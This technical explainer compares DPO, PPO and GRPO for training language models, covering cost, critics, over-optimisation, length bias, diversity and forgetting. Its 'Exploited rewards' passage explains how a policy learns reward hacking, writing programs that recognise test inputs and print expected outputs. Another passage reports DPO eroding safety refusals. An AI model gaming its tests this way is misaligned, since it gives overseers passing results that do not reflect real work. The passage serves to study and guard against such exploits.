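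To test whether useful token credit emerges, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary of a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the evidence qualitative. A stronger test would compare the token scores with measured outcomes from many continuations, as Li and colleagues did for PPO's critics.

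Rafailov and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely ones. In their theory, doing this with a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for high-reward responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, using five beams raised the win rate by 10–15%. Using more beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which looks like over-optimisation. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since beam search can also improve text from models trained in other ways.

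### Why value-based methods are rare

Developers begin reinforcement learning with a model that already writes well. Clavier and colleagues note that this gives policy-gradient methods a good starting point, but that the model's logits may be poor initial Q-values.

The size of the vocabulary adds to the problem, because a model may need Q-values for 128,000 tokens at every position, while a rollout shows what happened after only one of them. Yuan and colleagues reply that a language model already produces a logit for every token, so it needs no extra network to represent these values. That saves memory, but the model still has to infer the values of tokens it never tried.

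A single reward at the end also slows learning. If a method stores each value separately and applies the Bellman equation one step at a time, the reward for a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 updates to reach the first token. TBRM and ShiQ avoid this delay by summing the equation over many tokens.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that instability has discouraged developers from using value-based methods. In Q-learning, the target for one token includes the network's own estimate for the next, so the target moves as the network learns. Using a slowly updated copy of the network to compute the target makes it steadier but takes up memory. TBRM minimises a single loss directly, without this copy.

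Value-guided decoding also requires extra computation every time the model is used. If the value model scores ten candidates per token, a 500-token response requires 5,000 evaluations. Steering only 20% of tokens would reduce this to 1,000, but the value model must remain in memory. TBRM and ShiQ need no extra computation or memory during generation, because the trained model generates text in the ordinary way.

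Defenders also point out that value-based methods, unlike policy-gradient ones, can reuse old data. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the best policy using responses from other models, if the data cover the relevant situations. But their experiments used fresh rollouts of at most 2,048 tokens, so they tested neither this advantage nor very long tasks.

Hong and colleagues expect value-based methods to be most useful in conversations and other multi-step tasks, where early decisions affect later ones. ShiQ provides some support for this. On BFCL-V3, a test in which models call software functions over several turns, it earned more reward than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO. But ShiQ also used information about when each reward arrived, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the Bellman equation and how much from the more detailed feedback.

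## What does each pipeline cost, and when does a critic pay?

A training run needs memory for every network it uses and computing time to generate, score and learn from text. PPO needs the most of both, largely because of its critic. A critic can still save money by letting the policy learn more from each rollout. Whether that saving covers the critic's own cost depends mainly on how many rollouts each update uses and how expensive they are.

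### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A network being trained takes far more memory than a frozen one. Using Adam (the usual optimiser) and a common mix of numerical precisions, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

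| Pipeline | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
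| DPO with stored reference scores | Policy | None | 112 GB |

DPO's dataset never changes, so a developer can run the reference model over it once, store one log-probability per response, and then drop the reference model. GRPO can't do this because it generates new responses in every iteration.

The table assumes that all networks are the same size, but a critic can be much smaller than the policy. The largest InstructGPT run used a 175-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter critic. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 3,260 GB of memory, and the critic would take only 3% of that.

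The totals also leave out working memory, which can be larger than any of the networks. During generation, a model caches intermediate results (keys and values) for every token to avoid recomputing them. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of this cache as $2(S+T)Ld$ numbers per rollout, where $S$ is the number of prompt tokens, $T$ the number of response tokens, $L$ the number of layers and $d$ their width. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, 4,000 tokens take about 2.1 GB, and 64 simultaneous rollouts of that length take 134 GB. Many newer models shrink the cache several times by sharing keys and values between parts of a layer.

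### Sharding and adapters

Sharding splits a network's data across several GPUs, and ZeRO is a widely used scheme for doing this. At ZeRO level 1, every GPU holds all the parameters and gradients but only a share of the optimiser's data. On eight GPUs, each 7-billion-parameter network being trained then takes 38.5 GB per GPU. PPO needs 105 GB per GPU, too much for an 80 GB card, while GRPO with a reward model needs 66.5 GB. Level 3 splits everything, which lowers PPO to 31.5 GB and GRPO to 17.5 GB, but the GPUs must then constantly exchange parameters.

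Splitting a model can also slow down generation. Besta and colleagues cite AMD tests in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model generated rollouts 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast on one GPU as with each layer split across two or four. They recommend splitting layers only if a model doesn't fit otherwise. Frozen networks are easier to accommodate, because developers can store them at lower precision or run them on separate machines.

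Adapters save more memory. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that is trained while the original network stays frozen. If the adapter is 1% of the network's size, a 7-billion-parameter policy takes 14 GB for the frozen weights and 1.1 GB for the adapter. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so DPO and GRPO with a verifier both need about 15 GB. A critic with its own adapter on the same frozen weights adds another 1.1 GB. Memory is then little reason to avoid PPO, but an adapter may limit what the policy and critic can learn, and generation takes as long as before.

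### Why generation takes so long

DPO trains on stored responses, whereas PPO and GRPO have to generate new ones. A network can process all the tokens of a stored response at once, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. Generating a 1,000-token response therefore takes about 1,000 passes through the network, and adding GPUs doesn't let these passes run in parallel. Training on the finished response takes one forward and one backward pass.

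Besta and colleagues distinguish the total number of operations from the longest chain that must run in sequence. For models of equal size, their formulas give roughly the following work per response token, counting a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two.

| Work | PPO | GRPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run the reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
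| Run the reward model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run the critic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Train the policy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Train the critic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty would come to 4 units, the same as DPO, but would take much longer because it has to generate responses. According to figures that Besta and colleagues cite from OpenRLHF, a training framework, generating and scoring rollouts takes over 90% of the time in RLHF runs. Generation is inefficient on a GPU because the GPU has to read all the model's weights to produce the next token. Generating many responses at once lets them share each read, but the batch shrinks as short responses finish and the longest ones continue alone.

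Developers can reduce the delay by scoring finished responses while the model is still generating others, and by running generation and training in parallel.

### What DPO's pairs cost

DPO seems to need few resources partly because this accounting leaves out the creation of preference pairs, which requires a model to write both responses and a judge to compare them. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, so OpenAI needed between 132,000 and 297,000 responses, compared with 256,000 rollouts in the PPO stage. DPO would have avoided the PPO rollouts, but it would still have needed the ranked responses.

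Labels can cost more than computing. At the 2023 prices that Lee and colleagues used, labelling 60,000 pairs would cost about $3,600 with an AI judge and $40,000 with people. DPO and PPO with a reward model both need these labels, so the expense doesn't favour either one. It does count against DPO in a comparison with GRPO and a verifier, which doesn't need preference labels.

A verifier can label DPO's pairs at almost no cost, but each pair needs one correct and one incorrect response. Getting both takes three attempts on average if the policy solves the problem half the time, and about ten if it solves it 90% of the time.

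A developer can reuse the preference pairs for any number of training runs, for example to try different values of β. Public datasets lower the cost further, although their responses usually come from other models. Online DPO loses most of these savings because it needs new responses and judgements throughout training.

### Measured memory and time

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, measured several methods on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. GRPO generated five responses per prompt. Their own method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), trains a value model on the preference data in advance, then freezes it and uses it in place of both the reward model and PPO's critic.

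| Method | Memory per GPU, 8 billion | Time per step, 8 billion | Memory per GPU, 3 billion | Time per step, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0 GB | 70.2 s | 41.4 GB | 23.0 s |
| ReMax | 61.2 GB | 66.0 s | 26.9 GB | 44.1 s |
| GRPO | 64.4 GB | 57.9 s | 28.2 GB | 22.2 s |
| DVPO | 60.5 GB | 48.0 s | 27.5 GB | 13.0 s |

The larger model ran out of memory with ZeRO at level 1, so Huang and colleagues used level 3. At 16 bytes per parameter, a critic with 8 billion parameters split over eight GPUs should take 16 GB on each, which is close to the measured difference of 14.6 GB between PPO and GRPO. But GRPO uses only 18% less memory than PPO, compared with the 44% calculated for 7 billion parameters, because working memory takes up a large part of each GPU in both methods.

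The times are harder to interpret. ReMax generates only one extra response per prompt, yet on the smaller model it took almost twice as long per step as GRPO, which generated five responses. This suggests that the software had a large effect. The time per step also doesn't show how long a method takes to reach a given quality. For example, DVPO reached its highest reward on the 8-billion-parameter model after about 800 steps, compared with 1,250 for PPO.

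Huang and colleagues argue that a critic trained during PPO learns nothing new, because it learns only from a fixed reward model that was itself trained on the preference data. On held-out pairs, their frozen value model picked the better response 68% of the time, compared with 61% for PPO's critic. But this test doesn't measure how well either model predicts the current policy's rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that a frozen value model can't adapt as the policy changes. Their argument also doesn't apply to training with a verifier, because every checked answer provides new information.

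In the DVPO paper's tests, the method did at least as well as PPO. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers judged by an AI model, while PPO scored 36.3 and GRPO 34.1. Starting from a less heavily trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model, DVPO scored 11.8 and PPO 11.7.

### When a critic repays its cost

A comparison at a single batch size can't settle whether a critic is worthwhile. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, researchers at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University varied the batch size (the number of rollouts per policy update) across more than 1,200 training runs. Of these, 96 used language models and the rest used small networks that controlled simulated machines. PPO and GRPO used the same policy update rule and differed only in how they calculated advantages.

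The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, Qwen3.5-4B acted as an agent that entered commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests checked the result. GRPO sampled up to 16 rollouts per prompt, while PPO sampled one.

The researchers also varied how much PPO relied on its critic by changing the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage. A high weight means little bootstrapping. The table gives average test scores, in per cent, for weights of 51%, 14% and almost zero.

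| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, 51% | PPO, 14% | PPO, near 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 33.8 | |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 | 37.5 | |
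| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 39.1 | |

PPO did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. With the largest batches, GRPO matched the two versions of PPO that gave the final reward substantial weight and beat the version that gave it almost no weight. On terminal tasks, PPO's lead reached 5.9 points before disappearing at 2,048 rollouts.

On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, and needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 for training the critic beforehand, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all 50 to this run brings its total to 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also leave out the computers where the agents ran their commands. That computing grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would favour PPO further.

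At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO on terminal tasks with 18–29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO reached its best score with 1,024 rollouts, and quadrupling the batch did not improve it.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and their error bars reflect only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. Another run might shift a score by several points. The study used one starting model of 3 or 4 billion parameters for each kind of task and didn't vary the size of the critic.

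All runs of a given task also used the same number of steps and the same policy learning rate. A GRPO run with 128 rollouts per update and more steps might have matched PPO using less compute than one with 512. Developers often raise the learning rate for large batches, which could also change the point at which GRPO matches PPO.

PPO's critics also received information that the policy did not. In mathematics they received the reference answer and a solution, and on terminal tasks they received the hidden tests and the desired final state. Removing the extra information in mathematics changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points, so that information doesn't explain PPO's lead there. The researchers report no such check for terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.

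### Why larger batches favour GRPO

Larger batches average out noise but not bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* describes each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ measures how closely its average update points in the direction of the true gradient, with 1 meaning exactly. The noise scale ν measures how much individual updates vary around that average. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected alignment of a single update is approximately

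$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and ν = 4,000, and PPO has $c=0.9$ and ν = 2,000. With 128 rollouts, the expected alignment of an update is 0.18 for GRPO and 0.22 for PPO. With 16,384 rollouts, it is 0.90 for GRPO and 0.85 for PPO. The two are equal at about 6,500 rollouts. More bootstrapping tends to lower $c$, so the version of PPO that relied most on its critic fell behind first.

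Longer and more complicated tasks raise the noise, so GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO. In HalfCheetah, where a policy controls a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for runs of 5 actions to 4,032 for runs of 200. In the longer runs, PPO with little bootstrapping still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 rollouts per update. In Pendulum, a simpler task, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 rollouts per update for runs of 5 actions, 256 for runs of 25 and 65,536 for runs of 200.

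The formula predicted the measured alignments in these control tasks well, but the researchers didn't test the whole explanation on language models. The language model results follow the same pattern. GRPO needed a batch of 2,048 to match lightly bootstrapped PPO on the terminal tasks, which are longer, and 256 to 1,024 on mathematics. These tasks differ in many other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

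PPO may also benefit from more varied batches, because it can work with one rollout per prompt. A batch of 128 rollouts covers 128 different terminal tasks under PPO but only eight under GRPO with groups of 16. In checks on mathematics and control tasks, though, changing the group size had little effect on the direction of PPO's updates, which suggests that prompt variety wasn't the main reason for its lead.

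### Better critics

Whether a critic is worth using also depends on how well developers train it. Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, revived PPO for long reasoning. Both train the critic before reinforcement learning begins and use separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns from the actual final reward (λ = 1), while the policy's advantages can still use some bootstrapping.

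VAPO's developers reported that it outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 512. In Scale AI's experiments on mathematics, lightly bootstrapped PPO was slightly ahead at 256 rollouts but level at 1,024. VAPO's advantage might therefore shrink with larger batches, though its model and training data differed from Scale AI's.

*EVPO* bases its switch between a critic and sampled rewards on explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts:

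$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $V$ is the critic's prediction. If half of all responses succeed, the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is 0.25. A critic that reduces the remaining variance to 0.10 has an explained variance of 0.6. Below zero, the critic adds noise, and a sampled average is the better baseline.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, avoid the abrupt switch with Tether, which blends both baselines:

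$$b=(1-\rho)\,b_{\mathrm{group}}+\rho V$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{group}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. ρ starts at 0 and rises as the critic's predictions improve. If the other responses average 0.5, the critic predicts 0.8, and ρ is 0.4, then the baseline is 0.62. Tether computes ρ from earlier batches, which keeps the baseline independent of the response's own reward.

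Venkatraman and colleagues tested Tether on four kinds of tasks with 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. Tether earned more reward than an ordinary critic on all four. It did better than the group average on general reasoning puzzles and formal mathematics, about the same on predicting what programs do, and worse on Sudoku.

They also gave critics information that the policy didn't have, such as the solved Sudoku grid. This doesn't bias the policy's gradient as long as the information doesn't depend on how the current response turns out, so a critic can use a known solution but not the response's own test result. These critics produced the highest reward in all four such experiments. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed correctly.

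In the Scale AI mathematics runs, giving the critic hidden information made almost no difference to the policy, even though it raised the critic's explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97. At the start of a response, the critics with and without this information were nearly equal. Hidden information may therefore matter most when success depends on something that is hard to work out from the text so far. The two studies also measured different things: Venkatraman and colleagues compared rewards during training, while Scale AI used separate test problems.

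*Le Critique* doesn't establish that the gains justify the extra computation, because the researchers matched the number of rollouts but not computing time. They also used batches of only 64 or 128 rollouts, sizes at which the Scale AI results suggest a critic would help. On the other hand, they trained the critic for only 20 steps in advance and used no bootstrapping in their main experiments. Adding some bootstrapping by lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888, which leaves the final reward about 40% of its weight at the start of an 8,192-token response, clearly improved the results on reasoning puzzles.

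*Start Classifying* studies categorical critics, which change the training loss. Instead of predicting one number with a squared-error loss, they divide the possible rewards into ranges and predict a probability for each. With rewards of 0 and 1, such a critic estimates the probability of success. If it gives a successful response a 1% chance, the squared error is 0.98, about four times the 0.25 for a 50% chance. The usual classification loss, −log of the probability, is 4.6 against 0.69, nearly seven times as large, so it corrects confident mistakes more strongly. A categorical critic needs almost no more memory or time than one trained with squared error.

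Critics may have their clearest advantage when rollouts are slow. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal runs. GRPO can't use a group until its slowest rollout has finished, while PPO can use each rollout as soon as it ends. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that critics could eventually provide a training signal before a long rollout is over, but they haven't tested this.

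## How do the trained models differ in behaviour?

In their usual forms, PPO and GRPO learn from responses the model generates during training, while DPO learns from stored preference pairs. If a DPO-trained model behaves differently from a GRPO-trained one, the cause could be the loss or the data. The most useful experiments change one and keep the other fixed.

### Probability of good answers

DPO can make good answers less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. A pair with log-ratios of −2 for the chosen response and −7 for the rejected one has the same loss as a pair with +2 and −3, but at −2 the chosen response is about a seventh as likely as before training. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the loss function doesn't determine which.

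*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, but sometimes the probability moves to responses that mean the opposite.

Razin and colleagues showed this with a dataset of one prompt and two one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

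This happens because a model computes logits by multiplying its internal state by a vector for each token. A DPO update pushes that state towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a simple example, each vector has two components, the first representing agreement, and the vectors are (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.2, −0.5) for "Never" and (1, 0.2) for "Yes". If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is (0.2, 0.7), because most of the negative meaning they share cancels. A small step in this direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −0.06, −0.59 and +0.34. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which helps "No" but may not offset this effect.

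For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2$$

Models were trained on groups of 512 preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

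### Lost refusals and repairs

Displacement can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to every request and marked refusals as better. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO had to make one refusal less likely relative to the other. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusing was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

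The policy generated these pairs itself before training, so responses from other models did not cause the displacement. Pairs of similar responses cause it, and the loss allows it.

Razin and colleagues compared three fixes. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. This filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more, so it requires discarding most of such a dataset. Replacing the pairs with human-labelled responses from a variety of models also avoided displacement.

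A model can improve even as the chosen responses become less probable. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. The model then already matches the distribution of those responses, so nearly any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. In their tests on summaries, quality first improved as this average fell, then declined.

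Policy-gradient methods can start in the same way, because GRPO's first update on a pair of responses has the same direction as DPO's. But if "Yes" becomes more likely, GRPO will sample it in later batches, and its low score will reduce its probability again. Offline DPO can't correct itself this way because it trains on a fixed set of responses.

### Over-optimisation with a reward model

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with human labellers because tracking true quality throughout training takes very many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy with PPO and tracked the gold model's score.

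The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_R\log d)$$

where α and $\beta_R$ are constants fitted to the data ($\beta_R$ is unrelated to the KL penalty's β). If α is 1 and $\beta_R$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and has dropped to 0.8 by the time it reaches 100.

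Random noise explains only part of this. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Noise would therefore halve the apparent gains but not reverse them. A falling gold score means that the policy has shifted toward types of response that the proxy systematically scores too high.

Larger proxies trained on more data allowed higher gold scores, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, and at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

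The gold model was itself a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so people might disagree with both. The proxies in these tests stayed fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues' method updates the reward model on new rollouts. They report that the updated reward model also produced better policies. The win rate rose from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard v2.0, two tests of general requests. These gains in final quality don't show whether the peak and decline disappeared.

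### Over-optimisation without one

The same pattern appears in direct preference methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. For all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the dataset.

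Gao's formula also fitted these win rates well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO's win rates fell less than those of DPO and SLiC, and barely fell at 6.9 billion parameters, which supports the argument for giving the margin a fixed target.

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it still fits a reward to a limited set of comparisons, so that reward can still have errors. Because the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, an error in the reward immediately changes the policy's outputs. In PPO the reward model is a separate network, and its errors affect the policy only when the policy samples outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

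The loss also doesn't stop responses outside the pairs from becoming more likely, as with the bad joke in the earlier email example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less likely and shifted substantial probability to sequences outside it.

Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. So developers have to generate responses and judge them to find the best checkpoint, even though DPO training needs no rollouts.

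The two studies don't show which family over-optimises more, because they used different models, tasks and measures of quality. KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, for a similar gain. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 5.9.

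### Exploited rewards

Policy-gradient training finds faults in a reward by the same trial and error that finds good answers. For example, suppose the policy can't solve a programming task whose tests check only three inputs, but in 1% of rollouts it happens to write a program that recognises those inputs and prints the expected results. A group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one such program. If there is exactly one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.9 and the other 15 rollouts −0.26 each. The trick becomes more common with every such group, and soon most groups contain it.

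Learned reward models have the same weakness, and they also lack a clear line between a good answer and a trick. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an update that raises the reward also moves the policy towards responses that the reward model judges inaccurately. One of these conditions is that training exposes the reward model's errors, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the proof explains why new rollouts help repair a reward model.

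Developers can predict some exploits and block them in advance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, rewarded correct answers to questions about images and deducted 0.5 for any response under 20 words, to keep the policy from collapsing into very short responses. MiniMax had to guard against excessive length instead, because its reward model gave long answers higher scores.

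Offline DPO doesn't sample new responses during training, so it can't discover exploits that are missing from its data, though it can still learn ones that labellers preferred by mistake. A developer can inspect a fixed dataset before training, whereas with PPO or GRPO exploits may first appear partway through a run. Online DPO also samples new responses, so it needs the same monitoring as a policy-gradient method.

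### Length and style

Longer answers are the best-known side effect of preference training, and both families of methods produce them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO-trained models' responses kept getting longer after the models had stopped winning more comparisons. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that responses became much longer on average after GRPO training on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The longer responses included more detailed answers to harmful requests.

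Much of this comes from the data. If labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers, a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and so does DPO's implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of a policy's responses. Length was the best predictor for the smallest model and for policies that stayed close to the reference model. They suspect that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

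DPO can shorten answers too. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training models on new facts, first with ordinary next-token training on documents and then with preference pairs. After the first step, the model left out its reasoning, and ordinary DPO shortened its responses further. When the pairs were designed to remove differences in style, the model gave its reasons before answering. But 14% of the final model's responses repeated themselves up to the length limit, compared with 2.8% at the best checkpoint.

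The loss function also affects response length. GRPO divides by response length, which reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so length affects the size of the margin. Dr. GRPO and SimPO respectively correct these two effects, but they do not remove a judge's bias towards long answers. Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. A length-regularised version of DPO still showed the rise and fall in win rate, and it did worse than ordinary DPO when the policy stayed close to the reference model.

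### Diversity of answers

A policy can become more accurate and also more repetitive. For example, a starting policy might solve a problem correctly in two ways, writing solution A 30% of the time and solution B 10%, and answer wrongly the other 60%. If training only removed the wrong answers, A would rise to 75% and B to 25%. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one, which in this example is the 75/25 split.

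Their proof treats training as a series of steps that each fully refit the policy to its own correct answers, but ordinary gradient steps can favour the more common answer. If each answer had its own logit, the average update to that logit would be the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows, although both are correct. This fits the DAPO team's early GRPO runs, in which the answers within a group became nearly identical.

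A KL penalty counteracts the drift. When two responses earn the same reward, the policy that maximises the shared objective produces them in the same ratio as the reference model, here three to one. Many recent GRPO variants drop the penalty and so lose this protection.

DPO's effect on diversity depends more on the labels. A verifier gives two correct answers the same mark, so they never form a preference pair. A human or AI judge must usually pick one, and DPO then keeps lowering the other's probability, even if the judge had almost no preference. IPO limits this loss of diversity by setting a fixed target for the margin between the two answers.

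### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on a new task can damage skills a model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, starting from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO, but fell with supervised fine-tuning as the new skill improved, most sharply in mathematics. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

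The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor.

"RL's razor" is the researchers' name for the tendency of on-policy training to find a solution close to the original model. In the example with two correct solutions, the policy that writes A 75% of the time and B 25% has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy. Training on demonstrations that contain only B would give a divergence of 2.3 with the same perfect accuracy. On-policy training avoids this larger shift because it reinforces answers the policy already writes.

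To separate the loss from the data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Data | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Policy's own rollouts | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE on correct answers only | Policy's own rollouts | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed | No | High |
| A version of SimPO | Fixed, wrong answers from another model | Yes | High |

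How much a model forgot depended on where its training data came from, regardless of whether the method learned from wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a GRPO-trained model also caused as little forgetting as GRPO. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

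Chen, Razin and colleagues independently found the same difference in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the other tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and safety. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
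|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
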